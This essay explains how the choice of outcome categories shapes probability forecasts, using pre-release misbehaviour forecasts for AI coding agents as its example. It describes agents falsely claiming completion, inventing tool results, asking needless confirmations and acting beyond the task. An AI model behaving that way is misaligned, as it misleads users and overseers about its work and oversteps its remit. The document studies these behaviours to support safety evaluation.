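# Choosing outcome partitions for probability forecasts about AI systems

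## What is an outcome partition, and when does it affect a forecast?

An outcome partition divides the possible results of a process into categories so that the actual result falls into exactly one of them. Anyone who gives a probability for what an AI system will do uses one, even if the only categories are "it will" and "it will not". AI developers now make such forecasts before they release a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary use, then compared the estimates with the rates after release.

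Another team might have chosen five categories, or two hundred, instead of those 20 kinds. This choice doesn't affect the forecast probability that the model will misbehave if the forecaster has already worked out the probabilities and uses the categories only to state them. But it can badly distort the forecast if the forecaster uses the categories to work out the probabilities.

### The basic terms

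An outcome is one possible result of a process, described as finely as the purpose requires. A die roll has six outcomes. An event is a set of outcomes, such as the three even numbers. A partition divides the outcomes into events, called cells, so that each outcome belongs to exactly one cell. Splitting cells produces a refinement of the partition, and merging them produces a coarsening. For example, the partition into odd and even numbers is a coarsening of the partition that gives each number its own cell. Many partitions include a catch-all, which is a cell for every outcome not named in the others.

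A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence a person has before considering particular evidence. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines it as requiring that the probabilities given to a set of events add up to the number of those events that happen. A proper scoring rule penalizes forecasts so that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

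These forecasts concern learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes a typical training process. The developer trains the model on large and varied collections of data, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to teach it to reason before it answers. A die has six faces to count, and its maker has tried to make them equally likely. A language model has no comparable set of outcomes. Its possible outputs are stretches of text and instructions to other software, which are far too many to list, so people have to sort them into kinds.

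### A coding agent's run

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and calling other software tools. In one run, a user gives the agent a task, and the agent works on it and reports back. A grader, which may be a person or another model, then assigns the run to a category.

The coarse version has two cells, "acceptable" and "misbehaviour". The fine version keeps "acceptable" and splits misbehaviour into four:

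- a false claim of completion (the agent reports that the work is done, and it is not);
- an invented tool result (the agent reports the output of a test or search that it never ran);
- a needless request for confirmation (the agent stops to ask for permission it already has);
- an action outside the task (the agent changes something the user did not ask it to touch).

A run may show several of these faults, so the grader labels it with only the most serious one. From most to least serious, the faults are action outside the task, invented tool result, false claim of completion, and needless request for confirmation.

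The example is invented, but its faults have real counterparts. Williams and colleagues tracked categories that included "Misrepresenting Work Completion", "Lying About Tools" and "Confirmation Hacking". The remaining fault resembles one that OpenAI reported in its system card for the later model GPT-5.6, which showed a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

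For the five cells to be a refinement of the two, "misbehaviour" has to mean "at least one of these four faults" and "acceptable" has to mean "none of them". An agent that prints a user's password into a public log, but otherwise does exactly what the user asked, may then end up in the acceptable cell because nobody thought of that fault. A sixth cell, "other misbehaviour", would cover this fault. OpenAI includes a similar catch-all in the monitor it runs over its own coding agents. In *How Many Alternatives?*, Smithson (2009) points out that assuming a single complete partition means assuming that one knows all the possible outcomes in advance, which is not true in many practical cases of prediction and diagnosis.

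### Reporting a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has studied the agent and gives these probabilities for its next run: acceptable 90%, false claim of completion 4%, invented tool result 2%, needless request for confirmation 3%, action outside the task 1%. A manager wants only the two-cell version, so the forecaster adds 4, 2, 3 and 1 and reports 10% for misbehaviour. The total would still be 10% if the forecaster had first grouped the faults into "dishonest" (the first two, 6%) and "other" (the last two, 4%).

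This works because the probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the ordinary rules of probability. None is negative, the cells of a partition sum to 100%, and the probability of a merged cell is the sum of the probabilities of its parts. A second forecaster might break the last rule by giving 10% to misbehaviour as a whole but 4%, 4%, 3% and 3% to the four faults. Over 1,000 similar runs, the first figure implies 100 misbehaving runs and the other four imply 140. These predictions cannot both be right, because every misbehaving run falls into exactly one of the four cells. Höltgen generalises this into an argument for the addition rule. If a method's predictions are calibrated on a set that contains two mutually exclusive events, replacing those events with their union keeps the predictions calibrated only if the union's probability is the sum of theirs.

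Merging cells therefore only requires adding their rates, with no further judgement. For example, OpenAI's monitor gives the final turn of each coding-agent run a severity from 0 to 4, which is a partition with five cells. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4. In the comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, level 3 had a rate of 0.01% and level 4 never occurred, so "3 or above" also had a rate of 0.01%.

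Splitting the 10% chance of misbehaviour among four faults requires further judgement, because the total doesn't determine the probability of each fault. The forecaster also has to estimate how misbehaviour divides when it occurs, here in the proportions 40, 20, 30 and 10 percent. Getting those proportions wrong doesn't change the total. Even a forecaster who has no idea how the faults divide, and gives each of them 2.5%, still reports a 10% chance of misbehaviour.

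### Producing the probabilities

The partition causes trouble when the forecaster does not yet have the 10% and uses the list of cells to get it. The simplest way is to give every cell an equal share. This follows the principle of indifference, which gives outcomes equal probability when the evidence does not favour any of them over the others. Misbehaviour then gets 50% with two cells and 80% with five cells, four of which are kinds of misbehaviour, even though neither the agent nor the forecaster's knowledge of it has changed. A finer partition can also lower the probability. If the forecaster then splits "acceptable" into runs where the agent wrote tests and runs where it did not, there are six cells and misbehaviour falls to 67%.

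Partition dependence is a change in an event's probability that comes only from how someone divided the outcomes. Few people would forecast an agent's behaviour with no evidence, giving each outcome an equal share, but a weaker form of the same effect occurs in methods that do use evidence.

One of these is the pseudo-count, an imaginary observation that the forecaster adds to each cell before computing a rate from data. If an agent has completed 20 runs without inventing a tool result, the raw rate is zero, but 20 runs are far too few to justify a forecast of exactly zero. Williams and colleagues use half a pseudo-count on each side of a yes-or-no question, so that K occurrences in N cases give a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). Suppose that one of the agent's 20 runs contained a false claim of completion and the other 19 were acceptable. With two cells, misbehaviour gets (1 + ½)/(20 + 1), or 7.1%.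 With half a pseudo-count in each of five cells, the four faults together receive two imaginary observations instead of half of one, and misbehaviour gets (1 + 2)/(20 + 2½), or 13.3%, nearly double the two-cell rate from the same data.

The raw frequency, 1 in 20, is 5% under either partition, because merging cells adds their counts. The whole difference between 7.1% and 13.3% therefore comes from the imaginary observations. A forecaster could remove it by giving half an imaginary observation to "acceptable" and an eighth of one to each of the four faults, which would make the five-cell answer 7.1% as well. The two partitions would then agree, but only because the forecaster chose to start from the two-cell one.

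Human judgement is open to the same influence. Analysts often obtain probabilities by showing an expert a list of events and asking for a number beside each. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, a study of this procedure, found that the answers lean systematically toward equal probabilities over whatever events are on the list. Its explanation is that a typical judge begins from an "ignorance prior", an equal share for every listed event. For a rough idea of the consequences, imagine an expert whose evidence supports 10% for misbehaviour but whose stated figure ends up a quarter of the way toward the equal share. Shown two cells, this expert would say 20%, and shown five, 27.5%. (The quarter is an assumption made for the arithmetic and does not come from the study.)

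| How the forecaster arrives at the figure | Misbehaviour, two cells | Misbehaviour, five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Reports coherent probabilities already worked out | 10% | 10% |
| Takes the raw frequency, 1 run in 20 | 5% | 5% |
| Gives equal shares to the cells | 50% | 80% |
| Adds half a pseudo-count per cell to 1 run in 20 | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Asks a judge who moves a quarter of the way to equal shares | 20% | 27.5% |

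In the last three rows, each cell gets a share of the probability, an imaginary observation, or a starting point in the judge's mind merely because it is a cell. Splitting a cell creates more cells, and each gets its own. Cells in the first two rows get nothing merely for being cells.

Höltgen holds that every probability is the output of a prediction method, and treats the definition of the event (how much rain counts as "no rain", for example) as a choice made outside that method. This seems right for the first two rows. In the other three, however, the partition is part of the method, so changing the partition changes the method.

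### Labels that overlap

Many published lists of misbehaviours are not partitions. Williams and colleagues used a separate grader for each of their 20 categories to answer one yes-or-no question about the final response in a conversation. A response can receive a yes in several categories or in none. Williams and colleagues therefore forecast 20 separate rates, each with its own two-cell partition, and these rates need not sum to any particular total.

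Overlap between categories matters to anyone who wants a single figure for misbehaviour. After GPT-5.4's release, the graders found Misrepresenting Work Completion in 259.1 of every 100,000 responses and Lying About Tools in 206.8. From these two rates alone, the number of responses with at least one of the faults could be anywhere from 259.1 per 100,000, if every response with the rarer fault also had the more common one, to 465.9, if no response had both. Some responses may well have both, since a model that claims to have finished work it never did may also cite a tool it never used.

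There are two ways to turn overlapping labels into a true partition. The first is to make a cell for every combination of answers. Four yes-or-no labels give 16 cells, which is manageable, but 20 labels give 1,048,576. The second is to use a rule that assigns each case to one label, such as its most serious fault in the coding-agent example. This keeps the list short but changes what the labels mean. Suppose that 3 runs in 100 contain a needless request for confirmation, and that in one of those 3 the agent also edited files outside the task. Needless confirmation then has a rate of 3% as a yes-or-no question but 2% as a cell, because the run with both faults is counted under the more serious one. A forecast of 3% could therefore be right for the question but wrong for the cell. The order of seriousness affects how runs are divided among the four faults, but not the total rate of misbehaviour.

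### Dividing the past cases

After choosing the outcomes, a forecaster still has to decide which past cases to learn from. This is the reference class problem. Hájek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that when a proposition or event can be classified in various ways, "its probability can change depending on how it is classified". In Höltgen's example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, presumably based on data from women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors might have placed her in a different class and given a different number, even though the possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer, would have been the same.

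For the coding agent, the cases might be all its earlier runs, only its runs on the same codebase, or the runs of the model it replaced. Each choice can give a different rate for the same two cells, and the difference can be large. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, Williams and colleagues compared the rate at which the previous model, GPT-5.2, had misbehaved in use with the rate in a simulation. For the simulation, they took conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new response at a chosen point, and graded the result. For Lying About Tools, the GPT-5.2 rate was 65.0 per 100,000 responses and the simulated rate was 198.2. The rate after release was 206.8, so the simulation was much closer. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search, the GPT-5.2 rate was 11.0, the simulated rate was 1.7, and the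 rate after release was 35.2. In that case the GPT-5.2 rate was closer, though still far too low.

Those comparisons changed the evidence while keeping the event and the grader fixed, whereas the coding-agent table changed the cells while keeping the evidence fixed. A forecaster may have to choose both the evidence and the cells at once. Dividing both the outcomes and the past cases more finely leaves fewer observations for each combination, so the forecast depends more on pseudo-counts or judgement.

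The reference class problem may be less serious when one has to make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from systematically predicting many individual probabilities at once, and argue that scale helps to mitigate the problem. A developer that grades hundreds of thousands of conversations has that scale, while someone asking whether one new agent will misbehave on one unusual task has much less. Hájek also argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, as does the one that defines probability as frequency. The classical interpretation, for example, defines a probability as a proportion of equally possible cases. It requires no past cases, but someone still has to decide which possible cases to count.

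## Can probabilities be found by counting equally likely outcomes?

The classical interpretation, which finds probabilities by counting possible cases, comes from games of chance. It works well there, but it gives contradictory answers when there is more than one reasonable way to list the cases.

### Favourable cases and possible cases

Jacob Bernoulli applied the method in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) to drawing a ball from an urn that holds known numbers of black and white balls. He took every ball to be equally likely because there is no reason for one to come out more readily than another. If three of ten balls are white, the probability of drawing white is therefore 3/10. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the idea, reproduces the passage.

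Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known general statement a century later. As Hájek presents it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the probability of an event A is

P(A) = (number of cases in which A happens) ÷ (number of all possible cases),

provided that the cases are equally possible. Laplace explained "equally possible" as meaning that we are equally uncertain whether each case will occur. The cases are the cells of a partition. If there are n of them, each gets 1/n, and an event that covers m of them gets m/n.

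Laplace left the rule behind this definition mostly implicit. Johannes von Kries stated it outright in 1886 as the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921. Keynes made the equal probabilities relative to what a person knows. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva ties them to an explicit partition, where a person with no relevant evidence gives each of the n cells a credence of 1/n.

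The rule that outcomes we have equal reason to expect should get equal probabilities seems hard to dispute. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, gives the example of drawing a card from a shuffled pack. If we have no more reason to expect the King of Hearts than the Ace of Spades, it would make no sense to give them different probabilities.

### Why counting works for dice and cards

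Someone who rolls a well-made die 6,000 times will see about 1,000 sixes, as you would predict by counting one face in six. Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that this is by design, because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that every face has the same chance. Swapping the numbers on two faces would not change how the die moves. Shuffling cards has a similar effect, since it breaks any link between a card's identity and its place in the pack.

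Long experience also supports the count. Hájek notes that we know a good deal about coin tossing from our own trials, other people's reports and physics. We also use this knowledge to decide which outcomes to count. A coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, but nobody gives the edge a probability of 1/3.

A biased coin is harder for the classical definition. It has the same two faces as a fair coin, but heads may have a probability of 0.6. Hájek asks what the ten equally possible cases would be, if six of them must favour heads. Duncan (2012), in *On the Principle of Indifference*, a defence of the classical theory, answers by counting tosses instead of faces. He imagines a machine that launches a coin at one of ten speeds, starting with either side up, which makes 20 possible tosses. If the coin is symmetrical, turning it over before launching it at the same speed reverses the result,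 so ten tosses give heads and ten give tails. With a biased coin, some speeds give heads whichever side starts up. If two speeds do this, and the other eight each give heads from one starting side and tails from the other, then 12 of the 20 tosses give heads, which is a probability of 0.6.

This shows that the classical definition can produce unequal probabilities for heads and tails. But the 20 tosses get equal probabilities only because Duncan's description gives no reason to expect one launch speed over another. A real machine might favour the lower speeds, and someone would have to examine it to find out.

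A coding agent has no such symmetry, because nothing in its training makes falsely claiming to have finished a task interchangeable with asking for confirmation it doesn't need.

### One event, two partitions

In the coding-agent example, giving each cell equal probability made the probability of misbehaviour 1/2 with two cells and 4/5 with five. For any event that has more than one variety, the probability this method gives likewise depends on how the outcomes are divided.

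Take an event A, such as "the run is acceptable". Equal shares over {A, not-A} give

P(not-A) = 1/2.

Now split not-A into k cells, B1 to Bk. The partition {A, B1, ..., Bk} has k + 1 cells, so each gets 1/(k + 1). The B cells together make up not-A, so adding their shares gives

P(not-A) = k/(k + 1).

The two answers agree only if 2k = k + 1, which means k = 1 and nobody has split anything. The gap between them grows with k. Twenty kinds of misbehaviour would give 20/21, or about 95%.

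More generally, if a forecaster distinguishes k kinds of misbehaviour and m kinds of acceptable run and gives each kind equal probability, the probability of misbehaviour is k/(k + m). The forecaster can get any fraction between 0 and 1 by choosing k and m. For instance, someone who wanted to report 1% could count misbehaviour as one kind and divide acceptable runs into 99.

Two-cell partitions also conflict with one another. Duncan describes a puzzle that goes back to Keynes, about a book of unknown colour. If "red" and "not red" get 1/2 each, then so do "blue" and "not blue", and "black" and "not black". The probabilities of three mutually exclusive colours then sum to 3/2. Asking separately about each of the coding agent's four faults likewise gives each fault 1/2, for a total of 2, although every run falls under at most one of them.

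The derivation assumes only that the principle applies to both partitions, that an event has only one probability, and that probabilities of exclusive events add. Few people would give up either of the last two assumptions, so the dispute is about the first. Hájek quotes Terrence Fine's argument that the principle must apply to both, because someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. One popular response, which Eva traces to Keynes among others, is to apply the principle only to a preferred partition.

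### Two throws of a coin

This problem dates back to the classical definition of probability. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace considered the chance of getting heads at least once in two coin throws. He counted four cases (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails), three of them favourable, which gives 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert had counted only three cases (heads, tails-heads, tails-tails), because a second throw is unnecessary if the first is heads. Two of these are favourable, which gives 2/3.

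Laplace replied that d'Alembert's cases are not equally possible. Heads on the first throw has a probability of 1/2 and the other two cases have 1/4 each, so the probabilities of the favourable cases again sum to 3/4. He was surely right about coins. In 12,000 pairs of throws, one would expect about 9,000 with at least one head, while d'Alembert's count gives 8,000. But Laplace needed the probabilities of the cases to correct the list, and he had them because he already knew how coins behave. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* he called judging the probabilities of such unequal cases "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

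Physics has a version of the two-coin problem in which the finer count is not always the right one. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. Counting the particles separately gives four equally likely arrangements, like Laplace's four cases, and is called Maxwell-Boltzmann statistics. Counting only how many particles are in each state gives three equally likely arrangements: both in one, both in the other, or one in each. This is called Bose-Einstein statistics. Under Fermi-Dirac statistics, two particles cannot share a state, so only one arrangement is possible. Hájek points out that photons follow Bose-Einstein statistics, electrons follow Fermi-Dirac statistics, and no known particles follow Maxwell-Boltzmann statistics. Nobody could have learned which method applies to which particles by inspecting the lists of arrangements.

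### The cube factory

A quantity such as length can be divided without limit, so it allows even more choices of cells than coins and particles, which have a finite number of arrangements. Eva uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose all we know about a factory is that it makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. What is the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 foot?

Suppose a cube's side is at most 2 feet long. Dividing the probability equally between the intervals 0 to 1 foot and 1 to 2 feet gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1 foot. But the cube's face area is at most 4 square feet, and a side of at most 1 foot means an area of at most 1 square foot. Dividing the probability equally among the four one-square-foot intervals gives the same event a probability of 1/4. The volume is at most 8 cubic feet, and a side of at most 1 foot means a volume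 of at most 1 cubic foot, so dividing the probability equally among the eight one-cubic-foot intervals gives 1/8.

This is the earlier contradiction with different labels. The small cubes occupy one cell in every case, while the larger cubes occupy one cell by side, three by area and seven by volume. If the larger cubes occupy k cells, their probability is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 by side, 3/4 by area and 7/8 by volume. Spreading probability evenly over the nth power of the side gives a small cube a probability of (1/2)ⁿ, and Hájek notes that there are infinitely many such reformulations.

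The same choice arises for someone who is unsure how often an AI system misbehaves. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the coding agent misbehaves in somewhere between 1 run in 10,000 and every run, and wants the probability that the rate is at most 1 in 100. Spreading probability evenly over the rate gives about 1%. The forecaster could also describe the agent by the average number of runs per misbehaving run, which lies between 1 and 10,000. Spreading probability evenly over that number gives about 99%. Giving each power of ten an equal share of the probability gives 50%. All three descriptions are in ordinary use, and the forecaster knows no more about the agent under one than under another.

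### Bertrand's chord

Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. A circle of radius 1 contains an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. What is the probability that a chord chosen at random is longer than a side of the triangle?

The side has length √3. A chord whose midpoint is at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than the side exactly when d is less than 1/2. Shackel sets out three ways of applying the principle:

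- Fix one end of the chord and consider the angle it makes with the tangent, the line that just touches the circle there. This angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees. Chords longer than the side have angles above 60 degrees, which is 30 degrees out of 90, so the probability is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction and consider where it crosses the radius at right angles to it. The longer chords cross the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
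- Consider the chord's midpoint, which can be anywhere in the circle. The longer chords have midpoints inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2. This circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The angle method covers only the chords from one point, and the direction method covers only one set of parallel chords, which Franz Brentano raised as an objection. The circle looks the same from every point on it and in every direction, so the proportion of longer chords does not depend on which point the angle method uses or which direction the direction method uses. Shackel finds this appeal to symmetry compelling.

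In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the paradox as a proof that equal probabilities may become unequal when the outcomes are relabelled. Shackel considers it a genuine paradox because a principle that seems impossible to deny leads to a contradiction.

### Is the question just incomplete?

Many people outside philosophy think that Bertrand's question, like the one about the cubes, leaves out information it needs. Duncan agrees. He imagines a dial in the factory that controls cube size. If the dial shows lengths, the small cubes take up half of it, and if it shows areas, they take up a quarter. These are different factories, so their probabilities can differ without contradiction. Van Fraassen had already objected that this response gives up the principle, whose purpose was to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability. Duncan denies that the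 principle ever had this purpose. In his view, it only identifies equal possibilities and does not apply when the description fails to determine them.

That position is consistent, but it leaves the forecaster without a number in the cases where one was wanted. Duncan does offer a number for a narrower question, where we know that the factory works by side, area or volume and have no reason to favour any of these. Each then gets 1/3, and averaging the three answers gives 7/24, or about 29%. If volume were not on the list, the average would be 3/8, or 37.5%. This is partition dependence again, because the number now depends on how someone listed the possible factories. In an earlier paper, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argued that indifference between the competing measures fails as a general solution.

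Another way to avoid the contradiction is to compare how confident one is in different outcomes without assigning numbers. Eva first considers a version in which a person is equally confident in all the cells of every partition. This is consistent, but it absurdly implies that the person is as confident that a cube's face area is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4. They would therefore not pay a cent to exchange a million-dollar bet on the narrower range for the same bet on the wider one. Eva's own version avoids this by leaving some pairs of outcomes uncompared. It may well describe ignorance better than equal probabilities do, but it cannot produce the percentage that a pre-release forecast requires.

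### Does "equally possible" just mean "equally probable"?

Critics also accuse the classical definition of being circular. It defines probability by counting equally possible cases, but possibility does not seem to come in degrees. If "equally possible" means "equally probable", the definition uses the notion it is supposed to explain. Laplace described equally possible cases as those we are equally uncertain about, but this doesn't obviously remove the circularity, since being equally uncertain about several cases may amount to giving them equal probability.

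The usual reply is that cases are equally possible when the evidence for each is equal. The principle of indifference adds that equal evidence requires equal probability. Duncan points out that other theories of probability deny this. For example, some philosophers hold that a factory which has never made a cube has no probability of making a small one. They may be wrong, but they are not contradicting themselves, as they would be if "equal evidence" meant "equal probability". So if equal evidence makes sense by itself, the definition is not circular.

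It doesn't explain how to tell that evidence is equal. Hájek separates having no evidence at all from having evidence that is evenly balanced. He doubts that people are ever in the former position outside artificial examples. As for balanced evidence, the most obvious way to define it is that each outcome has the same probability given the evidence E:

P(O1 | E) = P(O2 | E) = ... = P(On | E).

On that definition, one has to know the probabilities before one can tell that the principle applies.

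Duncan answers by measuring evidence by the number of possible states of affairs behind each outcome, which involves no probabilities. But someone still has to decide what counts as one state of affairs. His example is an urn with two balls, each black or white. Someone draws a black ball, puts it back and draws again. Duncan counts three possible urns (two black balls, one of each colour, two white) and finds that the second draw is black with probability 5/6. Someone who treats each ball's colour separately would count four, because the mixed urn can arise in two ways, and would get 3/4. Duncan argues that the order of the balls is irrelevant, so the mixed urn should count once. Whether or not he is right, he has to judge which differences matter before he can count.

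For a die, people can mostly judge whether the evidence supports each outcome equally by measuring the faces and checking that the weight is even. The evidence about a coding agent's faults is much more mixed. A developer might know that an earlier model often claimed to have finished work it had not done, that recent training discouraged needless requests for confirmation, and that nobody has yet tested for actions outside the task. To say that this evidence supports the faults equally, the developer would have to judge how strongly each piece supports each fault, which is very close to judging how probable the faults are.

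## Is there one right partition to count over?

Assigning equal probabilities leads to contradictions only when people do it over more than one partition of the same outcomes. Forecasters could avoid this if there were a preferred partition, meaning the only one over which they may rightly assign equal probabilities. Philosophers have proposed several rules for finding it.

### The finest partition

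One rule is to split cells until none can be split further, then give each an equal probability. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a university course text, illustrates this with two coins. The finest partition has four cells, two of which contain exactly one head, so one head gets 1/2. Listing the possibilities as no heads, one head and two heads, and treating them as equally likely, would give it 1/3. Laplace corrected d'Alembert with much the same argument.

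A quantity such as length has no finest partition, because every interval splits into shorter ones. A language model's output does have one if the output's length is limited, with each possible output as a separate outcome, but giving all of them the same probability produces an absurd forecast. Suppose the coding agent's report to the user is ten tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and there are 100,000 tokens to choose from. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰ possible reports are gibberish, so equal probabilities make it practically certain that the agent will write gibberish. We have evidence against this forecast, since developers train these models to write sentences, but a forecaster who relies on that evidence is no longer just counting possible reports.

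Photons are another difficulty because they follow the three-case count that the coin example was supposed to correct. One can reply that swapping two photons doesn't produce a new arrangement, so three cases are the finest count for them, but physicists had to learn this from experiments.

A more careful version stops splitting at a suitable level. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Robert Smithson (not the Smithson who wrote *How Many Alternatives?*) develops one for defenders of indifference, though he ultimately argues against them. Suppose someone has a playing card. Dividing the possibilities into "three of clubs" and "any other card" would give the three of clubs a probability of 1/2, but "any other card" covers 51 possibilities, each on a par with the three of clubs. Smithson's constraint therefore allows equal probabilities only for cells that contain the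 same number of the most specific possibilities at the chosen level. The 52 individual cards meet this constraint, and so do the four suits, because each suit contains 13 cards.

Each card could be in a vast number of microscopic states, so why count cards rather than states? Smithson answers that we know a standard pack contains one card of each type, which makes the microscopic states irrelevant. That seems right, but nobody has comparable knowledge about the coding agent. A false claim of completion might be about tests, files or a whole project, and there is no fixed set of faults that contains one of each kind.

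### Alternatives of the same form

Keynes proposed a narrower rule. It forbids assigning equal probabilities to a set of alternatives if we know that one of them splits into incompatible alternatives of the same form as the originals. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Equal probabilities give France 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", equal probabilities give France 1/2. Keynes's rule excludes this two-cell partition because the British Isles split into two countries, the same kind of alternative as France. France also splits, into Paris and the rest of France, but these aren't countries, so the rule allows the three-cell partition. Keynes's rule therefore gives a reason to stop splitting, which the plain rule of using the finest partition does not.

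But it isn't always clear which alternatives have the same form. People also call England, Scotland and Wales countries. If we count them, there are five alternatives and France gets 1/5. Quantities are harder still, because any range of lengths divides into two shorter ones, so no range is indivisible. We could fix a smallest interval, such as an inch, but equal steps in length are unequal steps in area, so the cube factory's conflicting answers would return.

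The statisticians Kass and Wasserman, cited in Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), suggest using scientific judgement to choose a level of refinement that is meaningful for the problem. Most careful forecasters probably do this. The partition then depends on the forecaster's judgement, and two competent forecasters may choose different partitions.

### Three yes-or-no observations

The choice of partition also affects whether a forecaster can learn from experience. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to develop a logic of inductive reasoning, distinguished two ways of weighting a series of observations. If the coding agent runs three times and either misbehaves or doesn't each time, there are eight possible sequences. One way gives each sequence a probability of 1/8. The other gives 1/4 to each possible number of runs with misbehavior (zero, one, two or three) and divides each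 quarter equally among the sequences with that number.

| Number of yeses | Sequences | Equal weight on every sequence | Equal weight on every number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two | 3 | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| One | 3 | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| None | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the agent misbehaves in the first two runs. Only two sequences remain possible, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. With equal weight on every sequence, the probability that the third answer is yes is

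(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2,

which is what it was before the first run. With equal weight on every number, it is

(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

A forecaster who weights all sequences equally would still give the next run a 1/2 probability of misbehaving after a thousand misbehaving runs. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, compares this forecaster to someone tossing a coin known to be fair, who learns nothing about the next toss from fifty heads in a row. He counts Peirce, Wittgenstein and Keynes among those who accepted this weighting. Carnap at one time recommended giving equal weight to each possible number of times an outcome occurs, but later withdrew his support.

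The eight sequences form a finer partition than the four numbers. Counting over the finest partition gave the right answer for two coins, but here it stops the forecaster from learning anything about the agent. The rule works for the coins because we already know that they are fair and that one toss doesn't affect another, but we don't know this about the agent. Giving every sequence equal weight amounts to certainty that past runs are no guide to future ones, though it may look like the more modest assumption.

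### Causes before effects

Huemer looks for a reason to prefer the weighting that allows learning. He proposes assigning equal probabilities at the most explanatorily basic level. He counts one fact as more basic than another if it causes the other, comes before it in time, is about the parts of something when the other is about the whole, or makes the other true.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Dividing the probability equally between "on" and "off" gives 1/2 that the lamp is on, while dividing it equally among the colours gives 1/3. Most people would say 1/3, and Huemer's rule gives the same answer because the marble determines the state of the lamp. Another example is an artificial brain with 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. Dividing the probability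 equally among pain, pleasure and neither gives 1/3 that the brain is in pain. Dividing it equally among the physical states gives 2.5%, which is again the more sensible answer.

The rule also applies when a continuous quantity can be described in more than one way. Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that the drive takes at most an hour and a half, while spreading it evenly over the speed gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3, because over a fixed distance the speed causes the drive to take as long as it does. But this doesn't help with every such puzzle, and Smithson finds it unclear how the rule would apply to the cube factory.

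For repeated observations, Huemer supposes that the process has some fixed chance c of producing a yes each time. The chance explains the answers, so he spreads probability evenly over the values of c from 0 to 1. The probability of two yeses is then the average of c², which is 1/3, and the probability of three yeses is the average of c³, which is 1/4. After two yeses, the probability of another is (1/4) ÷ (1/3) = 3/4. Carnap's equal weighting of the possible numbers of yeses gives the same answer, which is an instance of the rule of succession.

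Huemer acknowledges that this depends on a view about laws of nature. A chance can explain events only if laws in some sense govern what happens. David Hume's followers hold that laws merely summarise what happens. On that view, the individual events are more basic, the sequences get equal weight, and earlier outcomes do not change the forecast for later ones. Huemer treats this as a reason to reject the Humean view. It could equally be treated as a weakness of the rule, since it seems odd that a forecaster must settle the metaphysics of laws before learning from two runs of a coding agent.

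People may also not know which level is most basic. A chemist who has never heard of subatomic particles would assign equal probabilities to hypotheses about atoms. Huemer suggests using the most basic level one is aware of and revising the probabilities on discovering a deeper one. If it is unclear which of two things causes the other, he would give each theory of the causal order equal probability and then apply the rule within each theory. The result depends on which theories one includes, just as Duncan's average for the cube factory depended on which factories he considered.

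The rule has since come up in arguments about what goals a trained AI might have. For the coding agent, the more basic facts would presumably be the numerical settings that training produced, which explain what the agent does. Nobody can yet sort those settings by the faults they lead to, so a forecaster could not count them.

### Will the chance stay the same?

Smithson thinks that indifference, if anything, supports scepticism about learning from experience. Huemer's derivation assumes that the chance of a yes stays the same from one observation to the next, which is close to what a sceptic doubts.

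Smithson reports Huemer's answer to this. Let s be the probability that the chance is stable. If it is not stable, assume the worst case, in which past observations are irrelevant and every answer is yes with probability 1/2. Twenty yeses in a row would then have a probability of about one in a million, compared with 1 in 21 if the chance is unknown but stable, so the yeses are strong evidence that the chance is stable. If s is only 1%, Huemer's formula puts the probability of another yes at 70% after ten yeses and 95% after twenty.

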